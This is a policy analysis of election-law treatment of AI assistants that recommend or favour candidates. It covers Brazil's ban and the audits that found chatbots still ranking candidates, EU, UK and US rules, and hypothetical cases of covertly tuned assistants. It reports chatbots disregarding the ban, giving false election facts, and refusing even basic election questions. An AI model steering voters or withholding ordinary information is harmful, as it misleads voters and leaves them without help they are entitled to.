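Courts offer some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, because she thought the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A company can use these precedents only if it is willing to sue an agency that regulates it.

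Supporters of enforcement can reply that doing nothing can also favor one side. If no official may look inside an AI company, its chief executive can secretly tilt an assistant that millions of people use, and voters will have only his word that he hasn't. That is a good argument for giving officials some power to inspect, but it doesn't justify letting them decide which political answers are accurate, and the FTC's proposal comes too close to that. A narrower rule would let officials act only when a company breaks a specific public promise, such as one not to give its assistant instructions about particular candidates. It would apply whether the instruction helped Quill or Drabek. However, officials could still choose which companies to investigate, and a company could avoid the rule by promising nothing.

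Congress tried to solve this problem for campaign finance when it created the FEC. No party may hold more than three of the six seats, and opening an investigation takes four votes, so neither party can open one alone. This makes the FEC hard for a president who is angry about a chatbot to use against its developer. It also means Lantern's chief executive has little to fear from the agency, especially while it has four or fewer members.

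## How did Brazil ban voting recommendations by AI, and what happened?

On 2 March 2026, seven months before a presidential election, Brazil's electoral court banned AI assistants from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a voter asks them to. The rule applies without proof of who paid for an answer, what the assistant's maker wanted, or whether a campaign was involved. Assistants continued to rank candidates after the ban, although the most alarming figures depend on a very broad definition of ranking.

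### Why a court could write the rule

Brazil's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, oversees elections, judges disputes about them and writes the detailed rules. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) cites the Electoral Code and two articles of the 1997 Elections Law as the basis for the court's power to make rules. Under Article 105, the court must issue the instructions needed to carry out the law by 5 March of an election year. Under Article 57-J, it must update the rules on online campaigning as technology changes.

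The court can therefore act quickly. In December 2025, it assigned a judge, Nunes Marques, to coordinate the revision. It held a public hearing in February and received 326 suggestions about the campaign rules. All seven judges approved the revision less than three months after the work began. By comparison, the FEC took more than a year to answer a petition about deepfakes.

But Article 105 also forbids the court from restricting rights or creating penalties that the Elections Law doesn't contain. Congress passed that law 25 years before ChatGPT appeared, so the court could ban chatbots from recommending candidates but had no existing penalty to apply if they did.

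### What the rule forbids

Resolution 23.755 amends the court's standing rules on election campaigning, Resolution 23.610 of 2019. The ban is in Article 28, § 1º-C. It applies to "application providers", the Brazilian legal term for companies that run internet services, if they offer AI systems. Even at a user's request, they may not:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances;
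- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly", including through automated answers.

Two further items ban sexual deepfakes of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

The paragraph contains no exemptions, even for news organisations, rankings based on opinion polls or products designed to match voters with candidates. An AI assistant therefore may not tell a voter whom to vote for, though her cousin may do so on WhatsApp, because the resolution elsewhere exempts private messages between people.

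American lawyers worry least about Case 2, where the voter asks for a recommendation. But if Quill and Drabek were running in Brazil, that case would cause Lantern's maker the most trouble, because the Brazilian rule expressly bars the defence that the company was only serving its user.

The rule also treats the other cases much alike. It forbids "any form" of favouring and doesn't mention intent, so even the unplanned skew in Case 1 could break it. If the company tunes Lantern to help Quill, it breaks the same rule whether it acts alone, with her campaign or for money. If Quill's consultant fills the web with pages that Lantern repeats, Lantern's maker could be in breach rather than the consultant, because this rule doesn't bind the consultant.

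Evidence is also much easier to get in Brazil than in the United States, where a complainant needs the company's hidden instructions or its executives' emails. A Brazilian complainant could prove an open recommendation with a screenshot, but would still have to ask the assistant many questions to establish a subtle skew.

However, the wording leaves two large gaps. First, the meaning of "rank" and "prioritise" is unclear. Any list of candidates has an order, and the rule doesn't specify whether listing them by poll results is a forbidden ranking or ordinary information.

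It is also unclear when the ban begins to apply. The resolution took effect on publication, but Brazil had no official candidates until the parties held their conventions and registered them, mostly in August. A company could argue that it can't rank "candidates" before there are any. That argument is weaker against the broader ban on political favouring, which covers parties as well as people. Most of the published tests took place before August, so it is an open question how many of the answers they collected were illegal.

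### What can the court do to a company that disobeys?

The rule sets no specific penalty, according to *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. Diogo Rais, an election lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but the amount isn't fixed in advance and a company could challenge it. Courts usually use daily fines to make someone obey an order. If a daily fine is the only remedy, a company could ignore the rule without being fined until a judge ordered it to stop.

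The Elections Law sets fines of 5,000 to 30,000 reais for unlawful online campaigning. They apply to the user responsible for the content and to a candidate who knew about it, so they are poorly suited to a company whose own product wrote the answer. They would also be trivial for OpenAI or Google.

Another provision makes internet companies jointly liable if they fail to take down AI-generated content that breaks the resolution's bans. A prosecutor could try to apply it to a chatbot, but it is better suited to shared posts than to private answers, because there is little to take down once a voter has read the answer.

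The court also told internet companies to write compliance plans that list what they will do about each rule, including Article 28, with deadlines and measurable indicators. A company that doesn't comply can't register to sell political advertising. This gives the court some leverage over Google and Meta if they want to sell it, but almost none over a company that offers an assistant and sells no political advertising.

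### Did the assistants change their answers?

A few weeks after the rule took effect, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates for the 2026 elections would be. All three chatbots ranked politicians. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the best options were Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais. Tarcísio had already ruled out running for president. President Lula came between second and fifth in the rankings. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, came last or didn't appear.

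OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates". Google said that Gemini responds to users' prompts and doesn't necessarily reflect the company's views. Google's answer is no defence in Brazil, because the ban applies whether or not the user asked for a recommendation.

The most systematic evidence comes from audits by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), a research organisation. The audits are called Boca de IA, a play on *boca de urna*, the Brazilian term for canvassing outside polling stations. The first round, *Boca de IA* (2026), took place in March, before the court published the rule. The researchers opened a new free account on each of seven assistants and started a new conversation for every question, so that earlier chats couldn't affect the answers.

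ITS Rio asked AI assistants who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, and who the best candidate was. It also asked who would be best on crime, health and the economy, who would make the best governor in each of five states, and how reliable Brazil's elections were. It repeated the test in May with nearly the same questions. In July it extended the questions about governors to all 26 states and the federal district, according to *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026).

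The table shows the share of answers that ranked candidates, by ITS Rio's definition.

| Assistant | March, before the rule | May | July, president | July, governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 67% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 100% | 81% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 67% | 85% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
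| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 50% | 81% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 81% | 93% |

The average rose from 66% to 78% after the ban, but this is weak evidence that the ban backfired, because Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. Meta AI refused political questions in March, but in May all its answers contained a ranking. ITS Rio suggests the change may be due to Meta's switch to a new family of models in April.

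The samples were also small. Each assistant gave about 11 answers to the relevant questions in both March and May, so ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% is a difference of one answer. In July, ITS Rio reported that 90% of all answers ranked candidates, but by then about four in five questions concerned governors, compared with fewer than half in May. The assistants ranked candidates more often in races for governor, so the new mix of questions raised the overall percentage. The safest conclusion is that the rule had no visible effect on most assistants in its first four months.

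### What counts as a ranking?

ITS Rio acknowledged that the court's four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest and prioritise) were unclear and that no settled case law explained them. It counted any ranking, whatever the criteria. According to Alves, the July round also counted answers that pointed to a favourite, gave one candidate more prominence than the others or picked out a few names without explaining why.

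Some answers would break the rule on almost any reading. In May, Grok answered the question about crime with a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado, then a prospective presidential candidate, as the one with the best proven record of reducing violence. Perplexity called Tarcísio "the strongest name" for governor of São Paulo, partly because the betting market Polymarket gave him an 82.5% chance of winning, even though the question was who would be best. Brazil had banned this kind of election betting the month before.

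Other answers are much closer to ordinary news. In July, Claude often began by declining to choose the best candidate, then listed the candidates in ranked order. Asked about the governor's race in Ceará, Grok avoided a direct recommendation but opened by saying that Ciro Gomes was the strongest candidate in the polls, which a newspaper would also report. If a judge decided that poll results are information rather than a ranking, the 90% figure could fall sharply.

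Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports on a survey of AI assistants by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. The assistants avoided recommending anyone, but named Lula first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro. Alphabetical order doesn't explain this, because Lula comes after both "Flávio" and "Bolsonaro". But Lula was the sitting president and led many of the polls, which are obvious reasons to mention him first, and Caparroz writes that the order is not a sign of political preference.

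ITS Rio reads the rule to mean that an assistant could break it by listing the president first. A literal reading of "prioritise" might support that. But if the rule treats the order of a list the same as "vote for Lula", a company has no reason to fix the worse answer first.

The audits also showed that the companies' models can comply with the ban at least some of the time. When ITS Rio asked who would make the best governor of Pernambuco, DeepSeek named nobody and suggested comparing the candidates' proposals, records and alliances. In July, ChatGPT answered the question about whom to vote for as president with a list of criteria, the first time since March that it had not ranked any candidates in its reply.

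### Recommendations tailored to the voter

ITS Rio used new accounts and gave the assistants no information about the voter. Ekō, an international campaign group that monitors corporations, tested how assistants respond when they have information about the voter's politics. Between 24 June and 1 July it created three fictional Brazilian voters with different political views and put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI.

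In most cases the chatbots recommended a candidate who matched the voter's profile, according to Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026). Grok told the conservative voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro and said that a vote for Lula "makes no sense" for someone with that profile. It told the progressive voter to choose Lula.

Taken together, these answers don't favour either man, but they are a clear example of Case 2 and the Brazilian rule still forbids them. The newspaper was more worried about errors. Meta AI answered that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor jailed over the attempted coup, when he had been both. A false answer like that doesn't rank or recommend anyone, so § 1º-C would cover it only if a court decided that it favoured the Bolsonaro family.

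### Enforcement before the October vote

The federal prosecution service, the Ministério Público Federal (MPF), was responsible for following up the audits. In an agreement with ITS Rio signed on 13 May, the MPF (2026) promised that its working group on disinformation would read the audit reports and contact any AI company that broke the court's campaign rules. ITS Rio would also supply material for recommendations to AI companies. The prosecutors planned to send these to the court, which could include them in its agreements with the platforms.

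The May audit is in the prosecutors' file, with their case number on every page. The prosecutors therefore had examples of rankings by all seven assistants several months before the vote on 4 October. The agreement commits them only to contacting the companies, and it is unclear whether they also sought an order or a fine before the vote. A prosecutor's letter to a company may never become public.

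Some chatbots were still choosing candidates a week before the election, after the parties had registered their candidates and despite any action prosecutors had taken. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026), published on 27 September, found that these chatbots first declined to pick a candidate and then picked one anyway. It also reported that the chatbots got most facts about the election right but cast doubt on Brazil's voting machines, and that the electoral court saw little reason to worry.

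The court's calm is hard to reconcile with its earlier warnings. In January its president, Cármen Lúcia, had said that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote. The court may have decided that the practical danger was small, or that fabricated videos were a more urgent problem. But a company deciding how much to spend on compliance would notice that its competitors had not changed their behaviour after months of published audits.

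Brazil also had no official test of compliance. In August, Nascimento (2026) argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that the country had the rule but still needed public tests to check whether chatbots obey it. Without an agreed test, a company can dispute ITS Rio's definition of ranking, and a judge has no obvious standard to apply. ITS Rio has at least preserved evidence by collecting assistants' answers about the presidential race and all the governors' races daily, in an archive that researchers and public institutions can request access to. But it collects the answers through the companies' programming interfaces, and they can differ from what a voter sees in an app.

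### Should a voter be allowed to ask?

Although ARTIGO 19 campaigns for free expression, it supports this ban on opinions, and it had asked the court for rules on AI companies. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work for ARTIGO 19 and two Brazilian internet research groups, IRIS and Aláfia Lab, called § 1º-C "very welcome".

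They worry that chatbots invent facts about candidates, which other AI systems then repeat. They cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information, rising to 13.3% among people aged 25 to 34. They add that each voter gets a personal answer in private, so other people can't easily notice errors or unequal treatment.

The last point is the best argument for the ban. Drabek can read and answer a newspaper editorial that endorses Quill, but he may never find out that an assistant recommended her in a million private conversations. The concern about false information supports a rule on accuracy more than a ban on recommendations, because an assistant can recommend someone for accurate reasons or get its facts wrong without recommending anyone.

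Boselli and colleagues criticize only other parts of the resolution. They object that the court did not clearly require companies to publish their compliance plans, which could make the plans a formality. On their reading, companies that don't sell political advertising don't have to write a plan at all. The resolution's text seems to impose the duty on every internet company, but they are right that the only stated consequence affects those that want to sell political advertising.

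Nunes Marques, who presented the resolution, wrote that the ban would prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote. He also said the new rules were not meant to threaten or punish those taking part in the election. He wanted to encourage campaigning in the "real world", which he described as immune to algorithms and online manipulation. The resolution expressly allows people to hand out leaflets in parks and street markets.

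His reasoning is convincing for hidden tuning, but less so when a voter has asked for a comparison and knows a machine is making it. She has chosen to use the algorithm, much as she might choose to read a newspaper's voting guide.

Voters could lose considerably from the ban. A voter has probably heard of the main presidential candidates, but in a large state must also choose among hundreds of candidates for Congress, and the ban covers those races too. Most Brazilian adults have to vote, including people who pay little attention to politics, and in the German test of Gemini, the least interested voters gained most from its advice.

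That advice is useful only if it is right, and the Brazilian tests found some bad mistakes. Assistants recommended Tarcísio for an election he wasn't contesting and rarely mentioned presidential hopefuls who were polling poorly. In March, Perplexity told a user that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026. These failures justify some caution about letting assistants advise voters. But they are also a reason to require better answers, because a voter who gets no help from an assistant may turn to a worse source.

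A broad ban can also reward unhelpfulness. Meta AI had a perfect score on ranking in March because it avoided political questions, but its answers also contained no references to official sources or the press. When ITS Rio asked who the presidential candidates were, it replied that it could find no specific information about them for that year. A cautious company could comply most easily by making its assistant always respond this way.

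An AI company could also challenge the ban in court. In 2018 Brazil's Supreme Court struck down a part of the Elections Law that stopped radio and television stations from airing opinions for or against candidates. A company could argue that banning an assistant's opinions is unconstitutional for the same reason. It could also argue that the electoral court exceeded its powers under Article 105 by restricting speech without a statute that mentions AI. The electoral court could reply that broadcasters still may not give a candidate privileged treatment, and that a chatbot's maker can still publish its own opinions elsewhere.

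The ban on "opinions" looks more vulnerable to this challenge than a ban on secretly favouring a candidate would be. A narrower rule could forbid hidden or unrequested recommendations but let an assistant that shows its sources compare candidates on the voter's own criteria. South Korea's limits on ranking candidates are another model. A narrower rule would be much less simple than the Brazilian ban, though, because a regulator would again have to find out what the voter asked and why the assistant answered as it did.

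## How does European Union law treat an assistant that favours a candidate?

Three European Union laws could apply to an assistant that favours a candidate: a regulation on political advertising, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The EU has no rule like Brazil's ban on AI voting recommendations. None of the three laws limits campaign donations, which member countries regulate themselves, so whether a company that tunes its assistant for a campaign has made an illegal donation depends on national law.

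The advertising regulation mainly covers steering that a campaign buys or requests. The Digital Services Act can cover unintended bias, but only in very large services. The AI Act may cover assistants that openly recommend candidates, but not before December 2027.

Suppose that Quill and Drabek are running for parliament in an EU country, and that Lantern has 60 million monthly users across the EU.

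### Is a slanted answer political advertising?

The advertising regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), political advertising means preparing, placing, promoting, publishing or spreading a message "by any means". People must normally do this for pay, through in-house activity or as part of an advertising campaign. The message must also fit one of two descriptions:

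- It comes from a political actor, such as a candidate or party, or someone makes or spreads it on a political actor's behalf. Purely private and purely commercial messages don't count.
- It is "liable and designed to influence" an election, people's voting behaviour or the making of a law.

This definition is much broader than the American one for electioneering communications. It has no minimum audience and isn't confined to broadcasting, so a private chat could qualify.

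The unplanned skew in Case 1 doesn't qualify as political advertising, because nobody designed it to influence a vote. Under the regulation's recitals (introductory notes that help courts interpret it), a regulator can't classify a message by its effects alone and must consider all its features, including its content, sponsor, timing, audience and objective. Even if Drabek could prove that Lantern's answers had lost him 5,000 votes, that wouldn't make the answers political advertising.

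In Case 2, the answer "Quill" is liable to influence a vote, but the better reading is that it isn't advertising, because the voter asked the question and chose the criteria, and the company doesn't care which candidate she picks. A regulator could still argue that a company which builds an assistant to give voting advice has designed it to influence voters.

Case 3 probably fits the definition, because the chief executive's hidden instruction is designed to hurt Drabek and the company carries it out in-house. But according to the recitals, in-house activity matters only for the regulation's chapter on using personal data to target political messages. The duties to label adverts and keep records are in a different chapter, which covers services that people provide to others. The targeting chapter might apply if Lantern brought up the lawsuits only with users whose earlier chats suggested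 they were undecided. If it brought them up with everyone, the company would not have to show voters a label.

The company could also claim an exemption for political opinions and other content under "editorial responsibility", which applies unless a third party pays. The company would face the same difficulty as under the American press exemption, because no editor reads Lantern's answers. A separate exemption protects opinions that people express in a personal capacity. The chief executive could use it for a social media post urging people to vote for Quill, but the company could hardly use it for millions of answers from its product.

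### When a campaign asks or pays

If Quill's campaign pays Lantern's maker to name her first (Case 5), the company is selling political advertising. The recitals list sponsored search results and "promotion in rankings" among the forms such advertising can take. The company would have to label the answer as a political advertisement, name the sponsor and the election, and tell users where to find a notice stating the amount paid and the origin of the money. It would also have to keep records for seven years and make the advert available in a public repository.

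These duties are designed for adverts with fixed content. Lantern might write 100,000 differently worded answers under one contract, and it is unclear whether the company would have to file all of them or only the instruction that produced them.

The regulation also limits who can buy political advertising services in the last three months before an election. Companies may sell them only to EU citizens, to foreigners who live permanently in the EU and can vote in that election, and to EU organisations that aren't ultimately controlled by any other foreigner or by an organisation outside the EU. An American donor therefore couldn't pay Lantern to promote Quill in September for a vote in October. The limit doesn't affect an American or Chinese company that tunes its own assistant, because that company isn't buying anything. The US ban on foreign election spending is stricter on this point.

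Case 4 is harder because Quill's campaign sends talking points but no money. Lantern's answers fit the first description in the definition because Lantern's maker writes them on a candidate's behalf. But the labelling duties apply to services "normally provided for remuneration". A regulator could argue that they still cover Lantern, since an advertising agency doesn't escape the rules by waiving its fee for one client. The company could answer that it has never sold this service to anyone.

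The company might also rely on an exemption for online intermediary services that take nothing in return for carrying a particular message. EU law classes search engines as intermediary services, so the company could argue that the exemption covers an assistant that counts as a search engine. But the recitals explain the exemption in terms of posts that users upload. It fits poorly with an answer that the company's own model wrote at a candidate's request, so the labelling duties should probably apply.

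The consultant who places many pages about Quill online is selling a political advertising service, and any website that takes money to publish the pages must label them. The labels must stay in place when someone spreads the advert further. If Lantern reproduced a labelled page, Drabek could argue that Lantern had to reproduce the label too. If Lantern instead summarised the page in one sentence about Quill's housing plan, that sentence would probably count as a new message, and the voter wouldn't learn who had paid for the original.

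### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Act.

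The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to users' prompts and can also search the web. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the "systemic risks" that ChatGPT creates, including risks to elections. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance.

The risks covered by these duties can come from a service's design, the way it functions or the way people use it. A regulator applying the duties doesn't have to find a sponsor, a payment or a political purpose. If Lantern were on the list, a hidden instruction would be part of its design, unplanned skew would be part of how it functions, and the consultant's pages would be a way of using it. All five cases could therefore be relevant to these duties.

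But the duty to manage risks does not require Lantern's maker to treat candidates equally. The company could discover a slight tilt towards Quill and conclude that it was too small to threaten the election. It would have more trouble dismissing a pattern across a whole country, such as the one the Dutch data protection authority found, in which chatbots mostly put the same two parties first. The law also does not make a single answer illegal merely because it recommends a candidate.

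It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service. OpenAI could similarly argue that a voting recommendation ChatGPT gives without searching falls outside the search engine.

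Vermeulen and Lemoine answer that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. They add that training data affects the information ChatGPT gives people, so a proper assessment has to cover the model in any case. Their argument is convincing because the same model usually writes both the chat answers and the search answers. If it learned in training to describe Drabek by his controversies, it may also do so when it summarises search results.

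Microsoft's Copilot came under these duties earlier, as part of the search engine Bing, which the Commission designated in April 2023. Gemini's position is less clear. It has its own web address, but Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, argue that Google's duties might extend to it through its links to Google's other services. A standalone assistant with 40 million EU users would have none of these special duties, however strongly it favoured one candidate.

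### What investigators can see

Designation could make it easier to get evidence of steering, which the company holds. Most American complaints fail for lack of that evidence. The Commission can investigate how a designated service works without first showing that the company had a political motive. It shares supervision of ChatGPT with Ireland's media regulator because OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland.

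Researchers vetted by national regulators can also request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's measures against them are adequate. As Vermeulen and Lemoine note, the group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly request data on how often Lantern recommends each party. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is less useful for studying an assistant because its conversations with voters are private.

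In March 2024, before it designated ChatGPT, the Commission sent questions about generative AI and elections to eight services, including Bing, Google Search and X. The next month it issued guidelines that treat both the creation and the spread of AI-generated content as possible risks to elections. Bing's first reply had left out internal documents about Copilot and an image generator, and the Commission demanded them in May. Stanusch and colleagues report that the companies' answers are not public and that the Commission had announced no formal investigation of Bing's features.

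X has built Grok into its platform, so X's duties can extend to Grok's answers. The Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, but that case arose from sexualised fake images, not from what Grok told voters about candidates.

### What is an assistant "intended" for?

The AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that supply AI systems for uses it treats as high-risk. Annex III, which lists these uses, covers systems "intended to be used for influencing" how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. It leaves out tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that schedules rallies.

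A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. Lantern's maker advertises it for recipes, spreadsheets and homework, so the maker can say it never meant Lantern to influence an election. It doesn't matter whether the system changes any votes.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on where to draw the line. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify these systems as follows:

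| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A feed that recommends political posts among many others | No |
| A general chatbot that declines to give voting advice, or gives only neutral facts about elections | No |
| A chatbot that a party uses to persuade voters | Yes |
| An AI tool that matches voters with parties or candidates | Yes |
| An AI tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and publish | No |

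Lantern in Case 2 is a general chatbot that does give voting advice, so the table doesn't cover it. Another passage in the draft would probably make it high-risk. If a company presents its product as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are foreseeable. Excluding voting advice in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's marketing encouraged people to ask for it.

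The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes this result but calls it "somewhat buried". The group wants the final version to explain when general chatbots are covered and which safeguards would keep them out.

The AI Act distinguishes a product's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Companies can reasonably object that the draft guidance comes close to treating a foreseeable use as intended if the company failed to rule it out. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission's position is still easy to defend for an assistant that routinely answers "Quill", since its maker knows about these answers and could stop them.

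The emphasis on documents matters in Case 3 because the chief executive's instruction about Drabek is secret. It won't appear in Lantern's advertising, and if the company also leaves it out of the technical documentation, Lantern would have no electoral purpose on a literal reading. The draft does tell regulators to focus on "underlying objectives", which should cover a secret instruction once somebody finds it. Until then, however, the company would avoid duties that it would have faced from the start if it had openly advertised voting advice.

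The same applies in Case 4, because the category doesn't depend on whether a party, a company or an advocacy group runs the system. If Quill's campaign built its own persuasion chatbot on Lantern's underlying model, the campaign could take on the provider's duties. In Case 5, a paid instruction to promote Quill also gives Lantern an electoral purpose. The consultant's writing software would probably fall outside the category, because the draft excludes tools that only prepare campaign material.

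### What high-risk status would require

A high-risk system is legal, but its provider must meet requirements before putting it on the market. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

The data rules could indirectly cover skew that nobody intended. Providers of high-risk systems must have ways to find and correct biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights. If Lantern is high-risk because it recommends candidates, its maker might have to check whether the training data skews those recommendations towards Quill. The maker has no such duty under the election category if Lantern gives no voting advice, even if its summaries of the candidates are just as skewed.

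These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. The duties will therefore not apply during France's presidential election in April 2027, but OpenAI's risk duties for ChatGPT will. Systems on the market before the rules take effect are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, though most AI companies update their assistants often.

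The two laws also overlap. Under a recital to the AI Act, models built into designated platforms and search engines are presumed to meet that Act's corresponding duties, unless they create significant risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. OpenAI might use this to argue that a risk assessment of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act should largely satisfy the AI Act.

### Safeguards that worked in English

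Under the Commission's draft, an assistant can avoid the high-risk category by refusing to give voting advice. Stanusch and colleagues tested how reliably assistants refused election questions in 2024, around the European Parliament and US presidential elections. They counted an answer as blocked if a separate safety filter appeared to have replaced it with a stock refusal.

The Copilot test used 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the European election and half about the American one. It put each question to Copilot twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 2,000 queries. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The size of a language doesn't fully explain the gaps, since Copilot blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish.

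In some languages, Copilot's blocking rate also depended on which election the question was about. Twenty of the questions were nearly identical for both elections, with little changed except "EU" or "US". Across all ten languages, the blocking rates for the two versions differed by only two percentage points. In Dutch, however, Copilot blocked 45% of the American versions and 25% of the European ones, although the European election was the one most Dutch speakers could vote in.

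The researchers also ran a smaller test by hand on Gemini and ChatGPT in five languages. Gemini answered only 2% of the election questions. ChatGPT answered most of them, sometimes wrongly. For example, it claimed that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of the European questions on Copilot in four languages. The blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. The researchers discovered this change by chance. Copilot had become more consistent across languages only because it blocked far fewer questions in the languages where the filter had worked.

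These results make the Commission's test of "sufficient safeguards" hard to apply. Copilot might have passed in English and failed in Greek, then failed in English a few months later. A company has to classify its system before releasing it, but can weaken a filter at any time afterwards. The final guidance would be more useful if it required safeguards to work in every language in which a company offers its assistant, and to keep working until the vote.

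The audit measured refusals, so it can't show whether Copilot favoured anyone. A high refusal rate isn't necessarily good for voters. Stanusch and colleagues prefer strict blocking to ChatGPT's approach, but they acknowledge that filters can block harmless information. A filter that stops 93% of ordinary questions about an election will keep many people from learning basic facts. The Commission's draft doesn't require such blocking, since it also allows an assistant to give neutral information about how to vote and who is standing.

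### Which law reaches which case

The table assumes that the Commission has designated Lantern and that the AI Act's election category already applies.

| Case | Advertising regulation | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skew nobody planned | No, because nobody designed it | Yes, if the risk to elections is serious enough | Only indirectly, if Lantern is high-risk for another reason |
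| 2. A recommendation the user asked for | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition | Probably, if Lantern lacks safeguards against giving voting advice |
| 3. Deliberate tuning by the company alone | Probably, but with no duty to label the answers | Yes, on the same condition | Arguably, once someone finds the instruction |
| 4. Deliberate tuning together with a campaign | Probably, with labels, though the lack of payment gives the company a defence | Yes, on the same condition | Arguably, on the same basis as Case 3 |
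| 5. The campaign pays the assistant's maker | Yes, with labels and records | Yes, and Lantern's maker must also put the adverts in a public repository | Probably |
| 5. The campaign pays a consultant to seed the web | Yes for the consultant and paid websites; probably not for Lantern's summaries | Yes, as a risk that Lantern's maker must assess | Probably not |

If Lantern had 40 million EU users instead of 60 million, the Digital Services Act's election duties would not apply. Lantern's maker could then usually leave an unintended bias towards Quill uncorrected without breaking any of the three laws.

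## What do the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea count as campaigning?

Suppose Lantern recommends Quill's party to 70% of the undecided voters who ask for its advice, and Lantern's maker has had no contact with the party. In Britain, whether this counts as regulated campaigning depends mainly on what a reasonable person would think the company intended and on how much it spent. In Canada, it depends largely on whether somebody paid to place the message. South Korea restricts the form of the answer. Media outlets and groups there may compare parties' pledges but may not score or rank the parties.

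Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that before the May 2026 local elections, one in seven British voters said they were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so.

### Britain's reasonable person

In the UK, the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* controls spending by "non-party campaigners", the people and organisations that campaign around elections without standing candidates. It covers spending that "can reasonably be regarded as intended to promote or procure electoral success" for a party, or for a category of parties or candidates, such as those who support a particular policy. Spending intended to damage a rival's chances also counts, and a campaign can meet the test without naming anyone.

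The test is objective, so a regulator doesn't need evidence that Lantern's chief executive wanted Quill's party to win. The Act also makes it "immaterial" that the spending had another purpose. A company that tuned its assistant both to please customers and to help Quill's party would therefore still meet the test in Britain, whereas in the United States a genuine business reason has usually been enough to defeat a complaint.

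The Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), a statutory code in force since December 2023, lists four factors for the regulator to weigh together:

- whether the campaign calls on people to vote a particular way, openly or by implication;
- whether its tone is positive or negative towards a party;
- its context and timing;
- how a reasonable person would see it.

"Vote for Quill's party" is an open call to vote, and its tone is favourable. Timing could help the company, because under the code a long-running campaign that continues unchanged is unlikely to count as aimed at an election. If Lantern had favoured the party for years, the company could argue that nothing had changed. If the recommendations jumped from 30% to 70% a month before the vote, the company would need to explain the increase.

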